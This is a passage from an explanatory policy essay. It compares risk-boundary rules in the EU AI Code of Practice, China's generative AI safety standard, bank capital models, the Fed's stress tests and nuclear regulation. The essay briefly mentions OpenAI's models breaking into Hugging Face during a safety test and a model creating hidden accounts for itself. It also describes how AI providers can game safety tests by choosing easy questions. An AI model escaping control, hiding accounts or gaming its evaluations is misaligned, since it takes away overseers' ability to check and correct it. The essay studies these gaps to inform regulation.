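The choice of scenarios affects most of the later steps, because the developer builds its risk model on them. The scenarios also set a minimum for the tests, since the Code requires testers to use state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities and to at least match what the attackers in the scenarios could do. That minimum is low if the only attacker is an amateur working alone, and adding a well-funded team that can retrain the model raises it.

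A developer can therefore still set boundaries within a risk it is required to assess. The EU's list included loss of control a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but whether a signatory's assessment covered an escape during a safety test depended on which scenarios the signatory had written.

### Open-ended testing and "similarly safe" models

The Code requires some open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour and abilities without a fixed set of questions. Such testing offers the best chance of finding a route to harm that no scenario covers. For example, if testers studying cyber offence notice that a model creates hidden accounts for itself, the developer has a reason to add a scenario and reassess the risk of loss of control.

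However, the requirement applies only when analysing risks the developer has already identified, so it doesn't require developers to explore a danger they dismissed earlier. The Code also sets no minimum amount of open-ended testing. It suggests that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations, but a developer could spend nearly all of that time on standard benchmarks.

Outside evaluators can widen the search for risks. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators before release, and afterwards give some of them free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

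Much of this outside scrutiny falls away if the developer judges a model "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a given risk. The new model must meet three conditions:

- the developer foresees no materially different scenario for it;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences;
- the developer knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

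The developer can then skip the independent evaluations for that risk and the free access for outsiders. If the model qualifies on every identified risk, the developer also no longer has to update the Model Report every six months. These exemptions are reasonable for a small update to a well-studied model, since testing the same thing twice adds little. But they depend on the developer's scenarios, so any gap in those scenarios carries over to the next model. For example, a developer that never considered escape during testing will find no "materially different" escape scenario in the next model.

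The reference model may not have gone through the Code's process. Any model on the market before July 2025 can be the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. It is unclear whether a model that has benefited from the relief can become the reference for the next one. If it can, small increases in risk could add up unnoticed over a series of models, a problem that OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids. The Code calls for a wide safety margin for uncertainty in these comparisons, which would help. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete all the steps it skipped.

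### How discrimination left the required list

The Code's list of required risks shrank as the drafts were debated. According to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), the first draft listed six. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed five, and the final version has four.

| Danger | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation, loss of control | Required | Required |
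| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Required | A candidate, which the developer may dismiss |
| Privacy violations, child sexual abuse material, major accidents | For consideration | Candidates, which the developer may dismiss |

The second draft gave the example of a model that many organisations use for high-stakes automated decisions, where one bias could harm many people. The third draft, in March 2025, made the assessment of discrimination optional. The Center for AI and Digital Policy objected that the draft had downgraded risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, privacy violations and threats to democratic processes. Of these, only discrimination had been a separate required item.

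The legal argument for the change was that systemic risks have to be specific to advanced capabilities, whereas even a crude program for sorting job applications can discriminate. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), rejects this reading as too narrow, because powerful models also amplify existing harms through the unprecedented scale of their use. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) adds that risks to fundamental rights are linked to how developers train and fine-tune the models. A separate joint letter, published by CDT (2025), warns that independent assessors would examine only the risks that the developer had selected, and that developers could refuse to give companies that build on their models any information about the other risks.

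Both readings of the Act are defensible. Its definition requires a link to advanced capabilities, but it also explicitly mentions fundamental rights. The drafters used the same definition when they made discrimination a required risk, so the law alone can't explain why they changed their minds.

Pressure from developers is plausibly part of the explanation. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that several large developers had said they would not sign the previous version. A voluntary code is of little use if the largest developers don't sign it, so their refusal was a serious threat. They also had good access to the drafters. For the last round, the European Commission (2025) offered dedicated workshops to developers and national governments, and the drafters planned additional ones for civil society and for companies that build on the models. The developers' leverage was limited because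 the Commission could impose common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025.

The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, and some changes went in the opposite direction. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed the second draft's numerical performance indicators and reduced the publication requirements. But it also extended the period for keeping records of serious incidents from 12 months to 36, and the final Code extended it to five years. Not everyone wanted a longer list of risks. In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face objected that the third draft had kept two of the "most problematic" categories of risk, and expressed concern about the effect on smaller organisations.

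Developers can evidently try to influence a list before it is finished, because they know which categories will be expensive to assess even if they don't know how a particular model will score. At least this change happened in public, where anyone could compare the drafts, whereas outsiders can't object when a developer drops a danger from its own unpublished notes. The objections probably had some effect, because the final Code includes non-discrimination among the examples that developers must draw on when they compile candidate risks.

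### Signatures and enforcement

The European Commission's list of signatories had 21 names in early September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and prove it another way, which the Commission expects to be more work.

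The Code describes itself as a guide and says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could therefore object to a signatory's scenarios even if the signatory had completed every step.

SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the rules applied from August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones. There has been little time for decisions on how many scenarios are "appropriate", and how much the safety chapter demands will depend on how strictly the AI Office reads such words. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may influence expectations outside Europe.

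### China's 31 risks

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 of the measures requires services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* traces the technical rules back to this article. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains that the rules give the assessment a clear standard.

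China's safety rules for generative AI services have had two versions. The first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, came from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The second, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, is a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect in November 2025. Both versions list 31 risks in five groups.

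| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Incitement to subvert the state; promotion of terrorism; pornography | 50 |
| Discriminatory content | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement; leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation; invasion of privacy | 20 |
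| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate medical information | 20 |

### How a provider passes

The standard fixes the categories and the pass marks, but the provider writes the questions. To pass the tests of a model's answers, it goes through these steps:

1. It writes at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks and every language and medium the service supports.
2. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture.
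3. It draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the first set. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, both when people check them and when software does.
4. It draws at least 300 questions from each of the other two sets. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one and no more than 5% in the other.

A model that refused everything would never produce a prohibited answer, but it would fail the last step, which checks that it answers the questions it should.

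The training data must also be checked by people, who must find 96% of a random sample of at least 4,000 items acceptable. The provider may not use any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Under the 2024 version, the provider could carry out the whole assessment itself or hire another organisation. If it did the assessment itself, people in three positions of responsibility had to sign the report.

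Not all of the numbers are strictly binding. The 2024 document used the word "should" for the size of the question bank, and under its rules such provisions do not affect the overall verdict. The 2025 standard puts the sizes in an appendix of reference methods, but the 90% pass mark is a requirement in the main text. CSET, which translated the 2025 standard, finds it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

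### What a 90% pass can hide

An overall pass mark lets a model fail badly on particular risks. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a risk category such as privacy can make up just 1% of the total, because the minimum is 20 questions. A model could give a prohibited answer to every question in nine such categories and still score about 91% if it made no other mistakes. The refusal test offers some protection, but it has to cover only the first two groups. The pass mark is also not weighted by severity, so an insult to one person counts as much as incitement to terrorism.

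The provider's freedom to write questions can have a similar effect. The minimum numbers add up to 1,130 questions (17 risks × 50, plus 14 × 20), which leaves the provider 870 to allocate freely. Suppose a model gives prohibited answers to 192 of the 1,130. On those questions alone, it scores 83% and fails. If the provider adds 870 questions that the model always answers safely, the score rises to 90.4% and the model passes. The standard requires a representative bank, so a careful inspector could object to a large number of easy questions.

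The 2025 standard also allows providers to prepare for the test with the kind of question it uses. One training measure it suggests is to build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. This can make a model safer, much as the barrier tests made cars safer, but a model can learn to handle particular questions without learning to handle similar ones. Neither the suggestion nor the test method requires providers to keep fresh questions for the final assessment. Monthly updates to the banks reduce this problem if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

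None of this proves that providers have gamed the test. To find out, someone would have to compare a model's score on its provider's questions with its score on questions the provider had never seen. The Chinese authorities could do this fairly cheaply with their own secret question bank. This would resemble the ICCT's comparison of official and on-road fuel consumption.

### Dangers outside the 31

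The Chinese list mostly covers content, and the test examines one answer at a time, so neither suits a system that acts on its own. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers may never write a prohibited sentence. Several groups in the list end with a catch-all, such as "other content" that the law prohibits, so instructions for making a weapon could still count as a failure. But a catch-all gives little guidance to someone writing test questions, and 20 or 50 miscellaneous questions could easily omit weapons.

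The 2024 document did mention some of these dangers. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But this warning was in the general provisions, outside the chapters that the assessment had to cover, so it had no test questions or pass mark. The main text of the 2025 standard has no equivalent. A provider can pass these tests without measuring such dangers, though China may deal with them under other rules.

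### Two lists with different gaps

Nine of the 31 risks on China's list concern discrimination, which the EU's drafters removed from their required list. None of the EU's four required risks appears as such on China's list, although China's entry on false and harmful information overlaps with the EU's entry on manipulation. Much of the difference reflects what each authority wants to prevent. China wrote its standard mainly for services that can influence public opinion, while the EU wrote its safety chapter for the most powerful models. A developer could cover every risk on one list and still leave out risks required by the other.

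The EU's arrangement is more likely than China's to cover new risks, because it includes a search for further risks and open-ended testing. Nobody outside the AI Office can easily tell whether developers use the search to add risks or treat it as a formality, because developers have to publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. The AI Office receives the full reports, so it could count how many signatories have identified a risk beyond the four listed and publish the total without naming them.

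China's categories look more rigid. There were 31 in early 2024, and the standard that took effect in November 2025 has the same number, though AI agents had become much more capable in between. But within the categories, providers have to update their test questions at least monthly and their lists of banned keywords weekly. The 2024 version also let a provider use a different safeguard if it could prove the effect was the same. Specialised services have less flexibility. For example, the provider of a cooking assistant can leave Chinese history out of the questions its model should answer, but must then add it to the questions the model should refuse. The EU's list can change more easily, because every signatory has to consider a new danger once the AI Office has drawn attention to it.

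Industry influenced both lists. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the Chinese standard, so some of the companies it governs helped to write it. The EU chose drafters without financial interests in the outcome, so developers had to lobby them instead. The EU's drafters were more independent, but discrimination was still dropped from the EU list.

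In Europe, the easiest way to game the rules would be to write few scenarios or to compare a new model with a convenient older one. In China, it would be to choose easy questions and train the model on them. Each provider in China writes its own questions, so two models that both score 93% have answered different ones, and a regulator can't tell from the scores which is safer. The scores therefore only appear to offer the comparability that fixed boundaries are supposed to provide.

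## Bank capital: internal models, standard formulas and stress tests

Banks offer better evidence than AI developers of how firms use their own safety models, because several banks often lend to the same company and estimate its chance of default. If the estimates differ, researchers can check whether the low ones come from the banks with the most to gain from them.

### What capital is for

A bank funds its loans partly with deposits and other borrowing, and partly with its shareholders' money, which is its capital. Suppose a bank has lent €100, of which €92 came from depositors and €8 from shareholders. The shareholders bear the first €8 of losses, but if borrowers fail to repay more than that, the bank can't pay back all its depositors in full. Regulators therefore set a minimum amount of capital. Banks usually prefer to hold less, since a profit of €1 is a 12.5% return on €8 of capital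 but a 25% return on €4.

The international rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors. Its first agreement, in 1988, sorted assets into a few groups and gave each a fixed risk weight between 0% and 100%. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight, added up the results, and had to hold capital worth at least 8% of the total. Corporate loans had a weight of 100%, so a €100 loan required €8 of capital whether the borrower was thriving or failing. This made banks easy to compare, but it also rewarded them for lending to failing firms, which paid more interest on loans that required no more capital.

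Basel II, which German banks adopted from 2007, let banks choose between two methods. The standard approach kept fixed weights for most corporate loans. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the bank estimates each borrower's probability of default over the next year, and a formula from the Basel Committee turns the estimate into a risk weight. The formula aims to cover the losses of a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. For a typical corporate loan (repaid over two and a half years, with 45% of the money lost in a default) it gives these results:

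| Reported probability of default | Risk weight | Capital for a €100 loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70% | €5.57 |
| 1.0% | 92% | €7.39 |
| 2.5% | 122% | €9.77 |
| 3.0% | 128% | €10.28 |

A bank that reports a borrower's probability of default as 0.5% when it is really 1% holds about a quarter less capital against the loan than it should. If it reports 2.5% instead of 3%, the error is just as large but the shortfall is only 5%. Banks therefore gain most by understating the default risk of their safest borrowers.

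### Scope and parameters

A bank can lower its requirement by changing what its model covers or by changing the numbers inside it. Only the first kind of change moves a boundary. There are several ways to do it:

- The bank can choose which portfolios to put through its own model and which to leave under the standard formula.
- It can leave a risk out of the model, such as the chance that a bond and the contract meant to hedge it stop moving together.
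- It can decide which book a position belongs to. The trading book is for positions that a bank means to sell or profit from soon, and the banking book is for those it means to keep, such as ordinary loans. The two have different capital rules.

The parameters include the probability of default, the share of a loan the bank would lose in a default, and the number of years of data behind an estimate. A bank that reports a default probability of 0.5% for a shaky firm has included the firm in its model but understated its risk, perhaps on purpose.

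### The same German borrowers, inside and outside the models

The best-known study of internal models, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015), uses loan records from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The study relies on how gradually German banks switched to these models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, often waiting for more data, so at any moment during the switch, capital for only some of the same bank's loans depended on its own estimates.

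The banks also estimated default probabilities for loans in portfolios still awaiting approval, which made a direct comparison possible. Suppose a firm has borrowed from two banks, and only the first bank's loan is in an approved portfolio. A lower estimate reduces the capital requirement for the first bank's loan but not for the second's. Both banks are estimating the chance that the same firm defaults within a year, so their estimates should be similar.

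Banks reported lower default probabilities for the same firm in the same year when the estimate determined their capital requirement. Across the approved portfolios, the estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. Loans made under the model-based approach had significantly lower risk weights than those under the standard approach, but they defaulted more often and lost more money.

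Default estimates were too low in every year of the sample, which ran to 2012, in the recovery as well as the downturn. A severe recession could lead even an honest bank to underestimate defaults, but it would not easily explain the errors during the recovery. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans to which they assigned lower risk, which suggests that the staff who set prices knew more than the reported figures showed. Interest rates depend on other things too, such as competition, so Behn and colleagues added a test based on the shape of the formula. The underestimates were much larger for borrowers with a low probability of default, for whom a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. A general weakness in the models would not obviously produce that pattern.

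These results are mainly about parameters. Banks also chose the scope of their models by deciding which portfolios to include, but the German rules limited that choice. Banks had to set out years in advance the order in which they would switch portfolios to internal models, move whole portfolios at a time, and not move them back. They began with the loans they knew best, for which the models should have done relatively well. Behn and colleagues treat this order as a possible source of error in their comparison and do not estimate how much banks saved by choosing it.

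They also compared two versions of the model-based approach. In the simpler version, the bank estimates only the probability of default, and the regulator supplies the other inputs. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose in a default and how much the borrower would owe by then. Both versions use the same inputs in the formula, but letting banks set more of them widened the gap between risk weights and actual losses.

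The reform partly achieved its aim, because banks' lending became more responsive to estimated risk. Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. But since the estimates no longer tracked actual defaults, the extra lending did not reliably go to safer firms. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn and colleagues, 2022), the final version of the study, concludes that banks "optimized" the rules to lower their capital requirements, and that those with more to gain underreported risk more.

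This may go beyond gaming. A bank that chooses the more favourable of two defensible estimates is gaming the rules, but one that reports a figure it doesn't believe is closer to supplying false data. Loan records can't show which the bank did, and a supervisor with thousands of parameters to check would also struggle to tell.

### Several banks, one loan

In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to one borrower under a single agreement. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared the risk estimates that members of the same syndicate reported to American regulators. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. These banks benefit most from a lower estimate because they are closer to the minimum capital requirement.

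To account for lasting differences between banks, such as natural optimism or worse software, Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself at times when it had more or less capital. The relationship between low capital and optimistic estimates held, and it was stronger for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, so they apparently contained less information about the borrowers.

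An earlier version of the paper, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), puts the gap in estimated default probability at up to 1 percentage point across a bank's whole portfolio. Under the Basel II formula, a bank that reports a 1% default probability needs about 20% less capital than a bank that reports 2% for the same loan.

Banks can have legitimate reasons to disagree about a borrower's risk. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, also used confidential supervisory data on banks that shared a loan, and traced part of the disagreement to differences in their credit models and in their private information about the borrower. A bank that has handled a firm's accounts for twenty years may have good reason to rate it more highly. The spread of estimates alone is therefore weak evidence of gaming. Stronger evidence is that a bank's risk estimates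 fall when its capital does, which long acquaintance with a borrower wouldn't explain.

Plosser and Santos's results concern only parameters, since every bank they compared had already put the borrower in its model.

### Trading losses beyond the reported limit

Banks have long measured the risk in their trading books by value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed only rarely. A one-day figure of $50 million at the 99% level means the bank expects to lose more than $50 million on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. Each day with a larger loss is a breach. Breaches give outsiders a check that most safety models lack, because the bank states its risk the day before the result is known.

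*The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that when a bank's equity capital fell, it had substantially more breaches in the following quarter. In the paper's first draft, from 2014, a drop of one standard deviation in equity tripled the number. The effect was especially strong at banks with large trading operations and when risk to the whole financial system was high, which is when accurate figures matter most.

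Breaches can also rise because markets become more volatile than any model built in good faith predicted. Begley and colleagues therefore divide the gap between actual and reported risk into a part due to the quality of the model and a part due to the bank's incentives. The Basel rules help to separate the two because they raise a bank's capital requirement in steps if it has too many breaches in a year, and the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly at one point. Banks' behaviour around that point suggests that at least some of the underreporting was meant to save capital.

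The breaches in this study could result from a model's scope as well as its parameters. A bank's reported risk may be too low because it assumed that prices would move less than they usually do, or because it left a category of price movement out of the model. Either would produce a breach, so counting breaches can't show which was the cause.

A change of model roughly halved the risk that JPMorgan reported for its Chief Investment Office in early 2012. The office, which invested the bank's spare funds, had built up a large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In January, with the position pushing the bank over its risk limit, the office switched to a new value-at-risk model that its own staff had developed. JPMorgan reported an average value at risk for the office of $67 million in the first quarter, but in May it went back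 to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million. The position lost about $6 billion that year. The office had a motive to welcome a lower figure, but the bank's own investigation found that part of the reduction came from a spreadsheet error that made prices look less volatile than they were. The case concerns how the model measured risk rather than what it covered.

The measured evidence from banking is therefore much stronger for parameters than for boundaries. It shows that firms under pressure report lower risk when their own numbers decide the outcome, and a bank gains in the same way if it leaves a risk out of its model. An omission is probably harder to catch, because defaults eventually reveal that an estimated probability was too low, while an omitted risk has no prediction to check. But a bank makes far fewer choices about scope than about parameters, so a supervisor who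 has to approve each scope choice can examine it closely.

### A floor under the models

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. If a bank's models produce €60 billion and the standard formulas €100 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion.

| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
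|---|---|---|
| Standard formulas | €100 billion | €8.0 billion |
| The bank's own models | €60 billion | €4.8 billion |
| Output floor (72.5% of the standard result) | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |

The bank must hold €5.8 billion, which is €1 billion more than its models require. If it lowers the models' result to €50 billion, it must still hold €5.8 billion. The floor therefore limits what a bank can gain by gaming its models, and the supervisor does not have to prove that it has done so.

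A bank can still understate its risk without reaching the floor. If its honest result is €90 billion, it could report €75 billion and hold €1.2 billion less capital. The floor also applies to the bank's total, so a cautious estimate in one place can offset an aggressive one in another. If the models give €20 billion for mortgages and €55 billion for corporate loans, and the standard formulas give €50 billion for each, the total of €75 billion is above the floor even though the mortgage figure is only 40% of the standard one.

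A floor also does not help with a risk that the standard formulas ignore. Regulators can let banks give their own government's bonds a risk weight of zero, so those bonds add nothing to a floor set at 72.5% of what the standard formulas give.

The drawback is that the floor partly restores the old flat charge. Once the floor sets a bank's requirement, the bank needs €5.80 of capital for an extra €100 loan to an unrated company (72.5% of €8), however safe the company is. A bank with excellent customers has to hold more capital than their risk justifies, so it has some reason to replace them with riskier customers who pay more. The EU began with a floor of 50% in 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030, so there is no evidence yet of how the full floor works.

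Under the same reforms, banks may no longer choose to use their own models for shareholdings or for operational risk, which includes fraud and system failures. For loans to large companies and other banks, they may estimate the probability of default but not the loss that would follow. This fits the German evidence, in which the models did worst where banks chose the most numbers themselves.

### Deciding which book a position belongs to

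The trading-book boundary used to depend largely on what a bank said it intended to do with a position. Before the 2008 financial crisis, capital charges for complex credit securities were often much lower in the trading book, and a bank could put such a security there by declaring that it meant to sell it. An inspector would find that intention much harder to check than the security itself. When the market froze, many banks couldn't sell, and took heavy losses on positions backed by very little capital.

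The Basel Committee's newer trading rules still refer to the purpose of a position, but they add lists that act as a category rule. Listed shares, options and positions held for market-making normally go in the trading book, and a bank needs its supervisor's approval to put one elsewhere. Unlisted shares, property and loans to households go in the banking book.

The rules also remove any capital saving from moving a position between books later. A bank may move one only in exceptional circumstances and with approval. Suppose a bond requires €8 million of capital in one book and €2 million in the other. If the bank gets permission to move it to the book with the lower requirement, it must hold an extra €6 million, so the total stays at €8 million. This deters gaming without requiring the supervisor to work out why the bank wants to move the bond.

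A similar rule covers risks that a trading model can't handle. To include a type of price movement in its model, a bank needs enough real prices to estimate it, for instance at least 100 observations over the past year. If it has too few, it must calculate a separate charge from a stress scenario that is at least as cautious as the model would have been. A rule like this would have given the grid company no reason to omit intrusion, because the substitute estimate would have been at least as high as an honest one. But the rule works only for risks that someone has identified.

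Lists work less well for new products, because a bank that invents an instrument combining features of a loan and an option can still argue about which list it belongs on. Several authorities, including the EU, have postponed the new market-risk rules, so nobody has yet measured whether the requirements reduce the shifting of positions between books.

### A test in which the regulator writes the model

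The US Federal Reserve's annual stress test of large banks is much closer to a fixed boundary, because banks choose neither the scenario nor the models. The Fed writes the scenario, usually a severe recession with set paths for unemployment, house prices and share prices. It then runs its own models on data from each bank to project the bank's losses over a little more than two years.

The Fed uses the result to set part of each bank's capital requirement. If a bank's capital falls from 12% of its risk-weighted assets to 9% in the scenario, the drop is 3 percentage points. The Fed adds a year of planned dividends, say 0.5 points, to get a stress capital buffer of 3.5%. The bank must hold this on top of the basic minimum of 4.5%, and the largest banks face further capital surcharges.

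The Fed's stress test applies the same hypothetical recession to every participating bank, so the results are comparable. But a danger outside the scenario does not affect any bank's capital buffer. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds and its depositors rushed to withdraw. The Fed had not yet included that bank in the test, but the 2022 scenario would not have revealed the problem anyway, because its short-term rates stayed close to zero, and low rates support bond prices.

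The test may also have become repetitive. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala examined four rounds of published results, starting in 2009. For banks tested in both 2013 and 2014, the projected losses in the two years were "nearly perfectly correlated", so a bank's 2013 result was a very good predictor of its 2014 result.

Much of this correlation is to be expected, because a bank's loans change slowly and the Fed should get similar results if it uses similar scenarios and models each year. The correlation also doesn't show whether the projected losses are too low, since it would be just as high if every bank's projected loss were half of what it should be. The predictability therefore isn't evidence that banks gamed the test, but it does mean that they could have learned from past results which assets the Fed's models penalised, even while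 the models were secret. Glasserman and Tangirala recommend more diverse scenarios, which would cover a wider range of risks and make the next test harder to predict.

### The argument over secrecy

Until 2018 the Fed gave only a broad description of its stress-test models, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). From 2019 it released more about certain equations and key variables, and showed how the models treated some hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still did not disclose the models in full.

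Suppose that loans to hotels and loans to offices would both lose 6% in a severe recession, but the Fed's model predicts 6% for hotels and 4% for offices. A bank that knows this can move $10 billion from hotel loans to office loans. The projected loss on that money falls from $600 million to $400 million, but the bank's actual risk stays the same. If every bank does this, the whole system ends up concentrated in office loans, where the Fed's model underestimates losses.

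Secrecy can also discourage useful lending. A bank that doesn't know how the model treats small-business loans may avoid even sound ones for fear of failing the test. Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyze this trade-off mathematically. In their model, disclosure leads to gaming, while secrecy leads to too little worthwhile investment. The regulator can correct the underinvestment by making a secret test easier, but they find that some disclosure can still be better, for example when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when a shortage of capital does little damage.

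An easier test is also easier for a reckless bank to pass, so using leniency to encourage good loans is more dangerous when banks are reckless. This explains the finding about risk appetite, which is surprising because secrecy might seem most useful against such banks. Leitner and Williams show how the balance between secrecy and disclosure depends on conditions like risk appetite, but they don't measure those conditions for American banks, so their results can't settle how much the Fed should publish.

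Errors in a secret model may also go unnoticed. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, argues that confidentiality prevents independent checks on how well supervisors' models perform. Using data from the 2008 crisis, he shows how inaccurate models could lead banks to put resources in the wrong places at considerable cost. This matters more when the regulator writes the model for everyone, because a mistake about office loans in the Fed's model affects all the banks rather than leaving just one with too little capital.

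### The Fed publishes its models

Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024, demanding more openness and a say in the test. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models in full, including each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, and the alternatives that staff had considered, according to a staff memo (Federal Reserve, 2025). It would also invite comments on the scenarios each year, and on any material change to a model before using it. American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reports that the board approved the proposal by six votes to one and released the existing models with it. Banks could therefore study the equations whether or not the rule became final.

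Michael Barr, formerly the Fed's vice chair for supervision, cast the only vote against the proposals. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that projected losses would become too low, partly because banks would game the models and partly because the new models were less conservative. He warned of an "ossified exercise that will provide illusory comfort". In a speech the month before, he compared full transparency to handing out a test in advance, according to *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*.

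*Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair, regretted that the Fed had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable. She has a fair point, because the test determines how many billions of dollars a bank must hold, and a bank that can't see the calculation has no effective way to show a mistake in it.

In February 2026 the Fed decided to leave banks' stress capital buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on the stress test models. Bowman said the delay would give the Fed a chance to correct any deficiencies, according to Mondo Visione's *Federal Reserve Board finalizes hypothetical scenarios for its annual stress test* (2026). In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) replied that the stagnation he had predicted was already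 happening, because the buffers would no longer reflect the banks' latest risks. A single pause during a change of system doesn't prove that the test will stagnate, but requiring consultation before every material change will slow each later correction, including urgent ones.

The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports. They largely follow the 2025 proposals. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian report on the announcement, describes two further changes:

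- Banks with large trading operations will face two sudden market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever produces the larger loss.
- From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's two most recent results. It expects the reforms together to cut the yearly variation in requirements by about half, without materially changing the total amount of capital.

Using two market shocks should make the test harder to game. A bank that arranges its trades to lose only $2 billion in one shock gains nothing if it would lose $5 billion in the other. A drawback of averaging is that it delays the effect of added risk. If a bank's result worsens from 3% to 5% because it has taken on more risk, its average rises only to 4%, and the full increase takes another year.

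Barr objected that the Fed's final rules would significantly weaken the stress test. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, would have the Fed stop using the test to set capital requirements and keep it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Banks would then gain less by tuning their portfolios to the test, but supervisors would need another way to set capital requirements.

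Nobody has measured yet whether publishing the models leads to gaming. Even if the Fed reveals each year's scenario too late for banks to rearrange their loans, the models carry over from year to year, so banks can adjust to them. The Fed could test for this by keeping a second set of models unpublished and running them on the same banks. If projected losses fell in the published models but not in the unpublished ones, banks would probably be moving into assets whose losses the published models underestimate.

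## Nuclear reactors: prescribed accidents and probabilistic risk models

Reactor regulators used fixed scenarios decades before the Fed wrote its first hypothetical recession. A design-basis accident is one on a required list that designers must show a reactor can survive. Designers assume the accident happens, however unlikely, and calculate whether the safety equipment can handle it. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) instead starts from many possible faults and estimates how often each leads to harm. American regulation began with lists and has gradually relied more on risk models.

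### The prescribed loss of coolant

The best-known design-basis accident is a loss of coolant. In most reactors, water carries heat away from fuel sealed in thin metal tubes, called cladding. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the reactor shuts down. If a pipe breaks and the water drains away, the cladding can overheat and react with steam, which produces hydrogen, and eventually the fuel melts. Emergency pumps have to replace the water before that happens.

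The American rule on these pumps, 10 CFR 50.46, dates from 1974. The current text is in the eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations). It covers pipe breaks of every size, up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe in the cooling system. The applicant's calculation must show that:

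- the cladding gets no hotter than 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C);
- oxidation uses up no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point;
- no more than about 1% of the cladding metal reacts to produce hydrogen;
- the core keeps a shape that water can cool, and the cooling continues for as long as the core needs it.

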